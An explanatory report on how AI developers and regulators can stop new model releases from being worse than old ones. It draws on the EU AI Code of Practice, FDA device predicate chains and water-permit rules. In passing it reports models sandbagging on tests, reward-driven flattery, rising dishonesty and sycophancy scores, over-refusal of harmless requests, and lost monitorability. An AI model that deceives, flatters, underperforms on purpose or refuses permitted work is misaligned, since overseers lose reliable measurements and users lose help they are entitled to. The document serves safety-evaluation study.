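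Many users also said that the newer models had lost their empathy, but Keeman and Keeman found almost identical empathy scores for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). The automated scoring may not capture what those users valued, and GPT-5-mini is much smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most people. Still, users notice a model's tone in every conversation, while few see how it responds to a suicidal teenager. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o's remaining users disliked a later model partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot.

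OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). By then, OpenAI had added warmer styles to its newer models. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, but the company gave 15 days.

### The case for keeping old behaviour

People build their work around a model's habits. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who relied on the model in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow". These were people upset enough to post, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

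Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme. About as many posts discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company as described experiences with the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as conceding that suddenly removing models people depended on for work "was a mistake".

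Software can depend on a model even more rigidly than people do. If a program expects a reply to contain only a number, a new model that adds a friendly sentence may break the program, even if its numbers are right more often.

A non-regression floor gives these users fairly little protection, because it usually covers average scores and they depend on particular behaviors of the old model. They would gain more from advance notice and a period when both versions are available. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 2026, and software developers could still use it after that. OpenAI also passed sensitive conversations to safer models to limit the harm from older ones while people were still using them.

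The stronger argument for preserving old behaviour is that an unexplained change may be a sign of a mistake. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings. It also accidentally shortened it on a third, and took 25 days to restore it. Comparing the third setting with the previous version would have been enough to detect the mistake, even without knowing the ideal thinking time.

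A harmless change can also have a cause worth finding. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had also favoured replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Replies using the personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two-thirds of the uses of "goblin".

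The habit then spread to replies that didn't use the personality. OpenAI had also trained later models on text written by earlier ones, which can pass on a habit in the same way as copying an old model without an answer key. The company had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the habit too. No test score had fallen, and the goblins hadn't seemed very concerning at first. A faulty reward could spread flattery or false confidence in the same way, and these are much harder to count than mentions of goblins.

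When a new model falls below the floor, the developer has good reason to delay the release until somebody has explained the change. If the explanation is that the old model refused harmless questions and the new one answers them, the developer should correct the test and release the new model.

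## How have regulators written "no worse than before" into rules?

A developer can change or abandon a floor that it sets for itself, but regulators have written similar comparisons into rules that a company can't change on its own. Some of these rules are decades old. Under the EU's rules for AI and the US rules for medical devices, a product that is no worse than an accepted one gets a lighter review, and a product that fails the comparison can still reach the market after a fuller review. US water law is stricter, because it bars regulators from loosening a factory's discharge limits unless a listed exception applies.

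### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, or risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

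A signatory normally has to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The signatory identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment has to cover four risks: large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

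The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lets a developer do less for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that poses no materially greater risk than a "safe reference model". The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons and still have to meet the full requirements on cyberattacks.

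A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the full assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has received the report. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 is excused from all of this.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. Another company's model can qualify too, if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's weights.
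3. There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models could have let unassessed models serve as references for new ones indefinitely. It probably matters less each month, because a new model has to be no more capable of harm than its reference, and few flagship models of late 2026 are as weak as one from early 2025. The exception is more worrying for small, cheap models, because an old flagship could still be their reference.

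The comparison also has three parts. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A lower score counts as better here, as it did when Google cleared most of its Flash models based on tests of other models.

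The Code sets no numerical threshold for "negligible", and it lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. But developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, as in a non-inferiority test, although the Code doesn't prescribe a statistical test.

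A low score is not reassuring if the model deliberately underperformed, so the benchmarks must meet the Code's general testing standards, which require developers to use methods that reduce the chance of this.

A model that passes is excused from several duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outsiders before release | required, if qualified testers can be found | not required for that risk |
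| Free access for outside testers after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | required | not required for that risk |
| Updated report at least every six months, for a developer's most capable models | required, with some exceptions | not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Published summary of the model's report | required where needed to assess or reduce risk | not required |

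The developer still has to identify risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a report that justifies its choice of reference and its comparison. Even with the comparison, it may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's product families to explain the aim. If a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it should have little extra to do for the two smaller models. That is sensible for models trained together, but the text isn't limited to them, so a developer could also use it for a series of updates, where small increases in risk can add up.

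### Can one comparison lead to another?

Whether they add up depends on whether a model approved by comparison can become the reference for the next one. The Code doesn't address this directly, but its wording suggests that it can't. Apart from the older models, a reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". If a reference loses its status and the developer can't find a replacement, the developer has to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for the model that relied on it. A model with exempted parts therefore hasn't completed the full process.

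A developer could argue that a model has completed the process once the developer has met all the Code's requirements for it, taking exemptions into account. That reading seems weaker because signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and long chains of comparisons would work against that purpose.

If every update must be compared with a fully assessed model, measured ability can't rise more than one margin above that model's. If each update can become the next reference, the limit can rise with each release, and a developer could release a long series of models after fully assessing only the first. The stricter reading still lets a developer adopt a more capable model as the reference, but only after assessing that model in full.

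A reference can also lose its status, for example because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases in mid-2026, a company could replace the affected model about three times before the deadline. The developer's other duties still apply during the six months. A serious incident involving a similar model is itself a reason to update the report, and if the risks prove unacceptable, the developer has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

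### A sample framework and the first enforcement

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a policy that a developer could adapt to meet the Code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary company, and METR warns that it doesn't believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The imaginary company follows the order the Code suggests when it checks a new model, looking first for new ways the model could cause harm, then comparing benchmark scores, then looking for any other change that could raise the risk. If the model passes, the company cuts back on outside testing, monitoring and publication for the risks concerned. It still runs lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within the established bounds, and it records its reasoning and evidence in the model's report.

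METR tightened two points between its drafts of August and November 2025. The November draft moved the lighter tests from the list of ways to save effort to the list of things the company would still do. It also requires the company to apply its full framework if a comparison fails for some reason other than the reference losing its status, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. The draft mentions no six-month period for this case.

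Neither draft sets a figure for a negligible margin or addresses chains, so a company that copied the text would still have to decide how to handle both. METR also cautions that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to the real-world harm a model could do. That is a serious problem for a rule based on those scores. Two models with equal scores on hacking puzzles could differ a lot in how well they attack a real company.

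The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says its powers include demanding documents, running its own evaluations, ordering corrections and imposing fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered independent outside testing and monitoring after release. These are two of the duties that the comparison lightens, so the answers may show how often developers rely on it. The Commission hasn't named the companies it asked.

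Official guidance has so far dealt with other parts of the Code. For instance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company should be responsible for risk. The closest guidance concerns "marginal-risk" clauses, which let some developers accept more risk if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The caution makes sense because a competitor's model is a poor baseline. If each company may match the riskiest rival, standards across the industry could fall even though no company acts first.

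The Code does use other companies' models as a baseline in one place. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But this baseline rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model for download, whether or not that model is safe.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

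The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on comparisons since 1976, and it allows the chains that the EU Code appears to rule out. Most new devices that need its review go through a process known as 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

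The first predicates were devices sold before 28 May 1976, when the law took effect. Most of them had never had a federal safety review. Once the FDA clears a device, that device can be a predicate too, so the clearance of a device on sale today can depend on a long chain of predicates that starts with one that was never reviewed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

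*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one of these chains for the ASR XL, an implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and wear could release cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

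The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial, based on a chain of 95 different devices going back more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. Many small changes along the chain added up to a new design that nobody had tested as a whole, and some of the original devices were bad baselines.

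One implant can't show how often this happens. In a broader study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Part of that gap probably reflects the type of device, since a heart pump and its predicate are both riskier than a thermometer. But the finding fits the idea that faults pass from one device to the next.

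*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) covers AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed along the chain of predicates. As a hypothetical example, software that outlines an organ on a scan might lead to software that measures it, and then to software that flags a suspected tumour. Each step looks small, but the last device can miss a tumour, which is a very different kind of failure from outlining an organ inaccurately.

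Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fault in such software is harder to notice than a failed hip implant. A missed tumour looks much like an ordinary diagnostic error.

### The FDA's response

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) process couldn't reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness as long as it only required them to be equivalent to earlier devices. The committee recommended replacing the process. The FDA replied that 510(k) should not be eliminated, but said it was open to other improvements.

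Since then the FDA has mostly tried to improve the choice of predicates. Guidance from 2014 rules out "split predicates", where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. In 2018 the agency reported that almost a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and said it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. Draft guidance from 2023 recommends predicates that have performed as well as expected and have had no recall caused by their design. But the law still allows a predicate that its manufacturer voluntarily recalled, and disqualifies one only in narrow cases, such as when the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated.

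Two other changes go further by reducing the role of comparison. In 2016 the FDA required full approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, which ended the chain of comparisons for that type of device. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet fixed performance criteria set by the FDA instead of comparing their product directly with a predicate. Such criteria work for products like surgical sutures, where engineers agree on what to measure, but would be much harder to write for a chatbot.

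### Updates approved in advance

Manufacturers may want to retrain AI software every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. To judge whether a change needs one, the FDA advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, rather than with the latest version on sale. This prevents a company from splitting a large change into many small ones that each seem too minor to report.

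A law passed in December 2022 added another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future updates when it first applies, and if the FDA accepts the plan, it can make those updates without asking again. FDA guidance asks for three things:

1. **A description of the changes.** The maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new models of scanner.
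2. **A protocol.** This covers the data, the method of retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve. The tests should also show that the update hasn't spoiled anything it wasn't meant to change.
3. **An impact assessment.** It compares each planned change with the device as it was before any of them, and considers the combined effect of making them all.

If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Anything the plan doesn't cover goes through the usual process.

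The law also prevents updates from starting new chains. Only the version that the FDA cleared or approved can serve as a predicate, not versions changed under the plan. A manufacturer could update its software ten times, and a competitor would still have to compare its product with the original. This is the clearest limit on chains in any of these regimes, and it requires no extra testing.

Such a plan works only if the developer can predict what will change. That is realistic for software that reads one kind of scan, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know which abilities or behaviors the next training run will produce. That developer could probably use a plan for narrow updates, such as a retrained safety filter, but not for a new flagship model.

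### Discharge permits that may not get weaker

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The permit lasts up to five years and limits how much of each pollutant the facility may release. In 1987 Congress added an "anti-backsliding" rule that generally bars renewed permits from setting weaker limits than the old ones.

The rule covers two main kinds of limit. The first is based on what treatment technology can achieve. If an industry has no national standard, the permit writer sets this limit by professional judgement, and a more lenient national standard issued later does not justify relaxing it. The second kind protects the quality of a particular river, and regulators can also relax it under a separate test. If the river fails its quality standard, they may relax limits based on a clean-up plan only if all the revised limits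 together will still bring the river up to standard. If the river already meets the standard, any change must be consistent with the state's policy against letting clean water deteriorate.

Congress also listed the circumstances that can justify a weaker limit:

- The factory has changed materially and substantially since it got the permit.
- New information has appeared that would have justified a weaker limit at the time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count.
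- The regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law when it set a limit by professional judgement.
- Events outside the discharger's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available.
- The discharger has received one of several variances named in the Act.
- The discharger installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit. The new limit may then reflect what it did achieve.

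Even with an exception, the new limit must be at least as strict as current national standards for the industry require, and it must not cause the river to violate its water-quality standard. Suppose a permit allows 10 milligrams of ammonia per litre, the factory proves it can achieve only 14, and the river would violate its standard at anything above 12. The regulator can relax the limit to 12 at most. The rule therefore combines a comparison with the old permit, which prevents unjustified weakening, with a fixed limit on how far a justified exception can go.

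The rule compares a new permit with the limit in the old one, not with the factory's actual performance. A factory that releases 4 milligrams under a limit of 10 keeps the limit of 10. A good year therefore doesn't tighten its limit, whereas an AI developer that requires each model to match the last one's score faces a stricter requirement whenever a model does unusually well. The drawback is that the rule doesn't stop the factory from going back up to 10. And because a tighter limit is hard to undo, a factory's owner has a reason to resist one even when the factory could easily comply.

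### Anchors, chains and exceptions

| | EU Code | 510(k) clearance | Change control plan | Anti-backsliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | a fully assessed model, or one sold before 10 July 2025 | almost any legally marketed device of the same use | the device before the planned changes | the limit in the previous permit |
| Who chooses it | developer | manufacturer | set by the plan | set by law |
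| Can an accepted product become the next anchor? | probably not without a full assessment | yes | not for other devices | yes, each new permit is the next anchor |
| If the product is worse | full assessment | another, usually fuller, review | no release under the plan | only listed exceptions |
| Fixed limit as well | risks must be acceptable by the developer's own criteria | specific requirements for some types of device | test results agreed with the FDA | national and water-quality standards |

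Each permit is the baseline for the next, so permits can form a chain as long as any in medicine. Small declines are less likely to accumulate along that chain because the rule has no general margin for looser limits. It doesn't need one because it compares two written limits, which have no measurement error, while a comparison of two AI models always has some. An AI developer could copy this by writing its floors down as numbers and changing them only for stated reasons, instead of recalculating them from each new model's scores.

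The water rule's exceptions are also more demanding than the EU Code's. A regulator decides whether a discharger qualifies and has to publish the draft permit for comment. Under the Code, the developer decides whether an increase in ability is minor and explains its decision to the AI Office, which may challenge it. A closed list of exceptions would probably be too rigid for AI at present, because developers keep finding unexpected faults in their tests. But the ban on using a new test method as an excuse is worth copying in part. A developer that changes its grader should have to rerun the old model with the new grader before claiming that a drop isn't real.

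Ardaugh and colleagues could trace the ASR XL's ancestry because the FDA publishes information on the devices it clears and their predicates. The EU Code, by contrast, drops the requirement to publish a summary for exactly those models that rely on a comparison with an earlier model. Some developers name that model anyway, as Google does in its model cards. If others don't, only the AI Office will be able to tell whether a chain of comparisons is forming.

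## How can relative floors, fixed limits and trade-offs be combined in one release rule?

US water law compares each new discharge permit with the old one and also sets fixed standards for the river. An AI developer could combine relative floors and fixed limits in a similar way, then use a weighted sum to choose among the candidates that pass both. The rule would have three steps:

1. Reject any candidate that exceeds a fixed limit, above all a limit on severe harm.
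2. Reject any candidate that is worse than the previous model by more than the margin on any protected measure.
3. Compare the remaining candidates and the previous model on a weighted total. Release the best candidate, or nothing if the previous model comes first.

Several published rules contain parts of this one, but the combination, the example below and the exception procedure at the end are illustrative and don't describe any developer's policy.

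Suppose a developer has three candidate models. Candidate C matches the previous model on all three safety measures and solves five more coding tasks in every hundred.

| | Severe violations (%) | Unjustified refusals (%) | Sycophantic answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Candidate A | 0.2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Candidate B | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Candidate C | 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Fixed limit | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
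| Margin (points) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest rate the floor allows | 0.5 | 7 | 10 |

The developer calculates the weighted total by multiplying the severe-violation rate by 10, adding the other two rates and subtracting 0.2 for each extra coding task solved per hundred. A lower total is better, and the previous model's total is 19.

| Rule used alone | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | pass | fail | pass | A or C |
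| Relative floors | fail | fail | pass | C |
| Weighted total | 17.5 | 16 | 18 | B |

Under the full rule, B fails the first step because of its severe violations, and A fails the second because it refuses too many harmless requests. That leaves C, which beats the previous model 18 to 19. The developer releases the only candidate that improves no safety measure and rejects one that would halve severe violations.

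### What each step adds

A developer who used only the weighted total would release B, which has more severe violations than any other candidate. Giving severe violations more weight could prevent this, but B would still beat A at any weight below 13.75. The weights are also hard to interpret. If harmless requests of the kind tested are 100 times as common as harmful ones, a weight of 10 means that one severe violation counts as much as 1,000 unjustified refusals. The fixed limit rules out B without anyone having to agree on how many refusals equal one severe violation.

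Fixed limits can leave a lot of room for decline. In the example, sycophantic answers could rise from 9% to 15%. A fixed limit also allowed a decline at the AI company xAI. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) accepts a model for release if it is dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. An earlier version of the framework had the same limit when xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was dishonest on 49% of the questions, up from 43% for Grok 4. Sycophancy, which had no limit, rose from 7% to 19%. Relative floors with one-point margins would have blocked the release on both measures.

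The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls such limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. That seems right for a limit that lets a model lie on almost half of a test.

The weighted comparison can reject a candidate that passes all the fixed limits and floors. Suppose a fourth candidate has rates of 0.45%, 6.9% and 9.9%, all worse than the previous model's, and codes no better. Its weighted total is 21.3, so the developer keeps the previous model. If the weights never changed and measurement were exact, the total could never get worse from one release to the next. Safety could still get worse, because a large enough gain in coding would make up for small losses on the other measures.

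The third step matters only if more than one candidate reaches it, which depends on the margins. The next table shows which candidate the full rule would release if the developer changed the margin for unjustified refusals or the weight on coding.

| Margin for unjustified refusals | Coding weight 0.2 | Coding weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | C | C |
| 2 points | A | C |

With a two-point margin, A passes the floors. It then beats C only if the coding weight is below 0.3. With a one-point margin, A fails a floor and is never compared with C, whatever the weight. A developer can therefore get the result they want by adjusting the margin or the weight, so both need to be fixed before anyone sees the candidates' scores.

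### Published rules with similar parts

Spotify uses a rule with four conditions to decide whether to release product changes, which Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. At least one "success" metric must improve significantly, every "guardrail" metric must pass a non-inferiority test, no metric may be significantly worse, and the experiment must pass quality checks.

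The third condition is stricter than an ordinary floor because Spotify's rule blocks a change that causes a statistically significant loss, even if the loss is smaller than the margin. This would prevent many small losses from adding up, but with a very precise test, the rule would also block changes whose losses are too small to matter.

Spotify's rule has no weighted step. Schultzberg and colleagues note that companies can combine several metrics into a single score, but that this usually takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and the score can be hard to interpret. The third step here has the same difficulties. Applying the weights only to candidates that have passed the other two steps limits the harm a bad weight can do.

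*AGO AI Quality Gate* describes a rule closer to the first two steps, for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Some failures, such as revealing personal data, always block a release, even if someone has mistakenly set the check to only record failures. For overall quality, the gate estimates the probability that the candidate is worse than the previous version by more than a margin (three points by default). It blocks the candidate if that probability is at least 80%, sends it to human reviewers if it is between 50% and 80%, and otherwise lets it pass. The gate never counts missing test results as a pass.

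Those default probabilities are lenient enough that a candidate with a 49% chance of having regressed by more than the margin would pass without review. In simulations of real regressions, one of the gate's stricter configurations still released the worse version 22% to 35% of the time. Lowering the threshold for review to 5% would make the rule roughly as strict as a non-inferiority test, but would require many more reviews.

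### Choosing the limits

Developers often base fixed limits on how their systems already perform. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) studied a marketing assistant over 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. Early runs completed about 92% to 95% of tasks, so its developers set the limit at 80%. A limit chosen this way is much like a relative floor that always compares new versions with the early one and allows a drop of 12 to 15 points. It catches breakdowns, such as two builds that cited sources in only half the answers that needed them, but performance could decline slowly for a long time before reaching the limit.

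In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose limits for companies that build products on someone else's model. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. They acknowledge choosing the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. The trial used 25 prompts, each run three to five times, for at most 125 runs. Even 125 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.4%, so meeting a limit of zero on a test that small is weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

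The three-candidate example has the same problem, because it treats the rates as exact. To show with 95% confidence that A's severe-violation rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need about 2,000 test prompts with no more than four violations. Showing the same for C would take about 14,000 prompts with no more than 56 violations, because C's rate is much closer to the limit. With a smaller test, C could fail the first step for lack of evidence.

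### Keeping the tests usable

A floor compares two scores, so both models have to take the same test. The marketing assistant's test suite grew from 59 cases to 133 as its developers added harder ones. On the 59-case suite, the assistant completed at least 98.3% of tasks in every run. The first run with 86 cases scored 94.2%. If the developers had anchored the floor to an old score of 100%, a two-point margin would have blocked that build, even though the drop may have come entirely from the harder tests. Rerunning the previous build on the new suite would have shown whether the harder tests explained the whole drop.

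xAI has handled such changes in two ways. In 2025 it discovered that its earlier model cards had reported refusal results only for English prompts, although the test covered six languages. It corrected the error for Grok 4.1 and warned that the new results weren't comparable with the old ones, but its table gave no corrected score for Grok 4. Later it changed how it graded MASK, so that a model that was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lying. This time xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave scores for both models under the new grading, and dishonesty rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. That is a small regression, but readers can at least see it.

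The new grading also shows that a fixed limit can go out of date. On a test where current models are dishonest less than 2% of the time, a limit of 50% is useless. A developer who changes a test therefore needs to rerun the old model and review the fixed limit.

Keeping a frozen test set beside the revised one also helps. The revised set covers new kinds of misuse, while the frozen set allows comparisons over many releases. If scores rise on the frozen set and fall on the revised one, the developer may have trained its models too closely on the old questions. Anthropic describes a team that already runs separate suites for measuring quality and for catching regressions. The frozen set has to stay private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without behaving better.

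Comparing each candidate with an older model as well as the last release helps to reveal slow declines. Google DeepMind reports that its specialist testers did something similar for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They compared its content safety with that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and compared it with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for problems outside the company's strict policies. For a long-term check, the developer would have to keep the same older model working and compare against it for several releases.

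When a model fails in use, the failure should become a test. Anthropic advises companies that use coding agents to have the team responsible for an incident write the test, and to keep it in the suite permanently. Tests collected this way favour the new model because they consist of the old model's failures. The developer should therefore report their results separately from those on a random sample of ordinary requests.

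Some tests turn out to be faulty and have to be retired. One analysis found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites this example and proposes a procedure for retiring or repairing tests. Reviewers assess the fault, publish a report that gives their reasons and explains how to interpret past results, and then notify the test's users. Anyone affected can appeal. *Deprecating Benchmarks* also warns that AI companies have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good.

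With floors, a developer may also be tempted to retire a test because the candidate has just failed it. A simple precaution would be to drop a test during a release decision only if reviewers outside the product team agree that it is faulty. The developer would then rescore both models without the faulty questions and publish both the original and revised results.

San Joaquin and colleagues also list saturation, where scores approach the maximum, as a reason to retire a test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used tests, explains that a saturated test can no longer tell the top models apart. Such a test can still be useful for a floor. The marketing assistant passed every test of tracking earlier conversation in all 38 runs, and Maiorano kept the measure because a sudden drop would reveal a fault. The developer would still need harder tests to notice smaller changes.

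### Making exceptions

Candidate A breaches the floor on refusals by half a point. If the developer never makes exceptions, A's improvement on severe violations is lost. Out of a million harmful requests, the previous model and C would each commit about 4,000 severe violations, and A about 2,000. Out of a million harmless requests of the kind tested, A would refuse about 15,000 more than the previous model or C. If such harmless requests are 100 times as common as harmful ones, A would make 750 extra refusals for each severe violation it prevents. The developer's weights treat a severe violation as equal to 1,000 refusals, so this trade-off would favor A even before counting the fall in sycophancy.

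An exception procedure lets the developer consider A without widening the margin for every later model. The table shows one possible procedure.

| Question | General rule | For candidate A |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve a regression? | a named safety lead and a reviewer from outside the product team, neither responsible for the launch date | both must agree |
| What evidence do they need? | fresh tests of the gain and the loss, a breakdown of who is affected, and an attempt to repair the model | A still halves severe violations on new prompts, and no group of users bears most of the extra refusals |
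| Does the floor move? | no, but the reviewers set a temporary limit | the limit for refusals is 8% for now and then returns to 7% |
| When must the loss be recovered? | within six months | a later model must refuse at most 7% |

Existing practices support parts of this rule. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, recommends that teams at the rental company Airbnb set their release conditions early and name one person to settle disagreements about good and bad behaviour. Airbnb's older system for testing product changes, described by InfoQ (2021), has an "escalation threshold" for drops in a metric, with a stricter guardrail for sensitive metrics such as revenue. The six-month deadline matches the time the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer to replace a reference model that has lost its status.

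The reviewers should also see any objections from testers, because good scores aren't enough reason to dismiss them. OpenAI overrode testers' doubts when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

After the release, A's low rate of severe violations becomes the anchor for that measure, so later models may not exceed 0.3%. The developer must then reduce refusals without losing that gain. It might do this by applying A's extra caution to fewer users. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If nothing works by the deadline, the developer can propose a permanent change to the refusal floor and publish its reasons. Without that option, floors that tighten after every gain could eventually block every good candidate.

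Severe-harm limits shouldn't be open to this kind of exception, so B would stay blocked. The limit is harder to apply when a developer discovers that the model already in use exceeds it. If that model has a severe-violation rate of 0.8% and the candidate has one of 0.6%, blocking the candidate leaves users with the more dangerous model. The developer should withdraw the old model if it can. Otherwise it makes sense to release the candidate as a stopgap and keep working on one that meets the limit.

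The main objection to exceptions is that they can make the rule meaningless. Three of the six Gemini Flash updates would have breached a two-point floor on at least one published measure. If a developer needs an exception for every second release, its reviewers are in effect deciding releases case by case. The developer could publish the number of exceptions each year and treat a high number as a sign that it has chosen the wrong margins or protected too many measures.

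Exceptions can also add up. Suppose each one allows refusals to rise by another 1.5 percentage points, and each new model becomes the anchor. Refusals would go from 6% to 7.5% and then 9%, and only the fixed limit of 10% would stop the next rise. If the floor instead stays the same and the developer can have only one open exception for each measure, refusals can't go above 8% unless the developer publicly changes the floor.

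Exceptions are hardest to trust when they are made after the results are known. When xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's results on MASK, a test of dishonesty, weren't a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company's limit on dishonesty had no exemption for coding models. The exemption may have been reasonable, but xAI could have written it into the framework beforehand. Spotify similarly warns its teams that people who choose guardrails for a product experiment after seeing the results will find a way to explain away every regression. It says it rolls back 42% of its experiments and considers this a sign that the system works.

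A developer can also remove a limit altogether. The section on accepting risks in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer contains the 50% figure for dishonesty. It says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Hard cases require judgement, but outsiders can't check that judgement against a number.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra met some of the conditions in the table, because the company disclosed the loss of monitorability and gave evidence of gains elsewhere. But it set no date for recovering the loss and no numerical limit on further loss, and this procedure would have required both.
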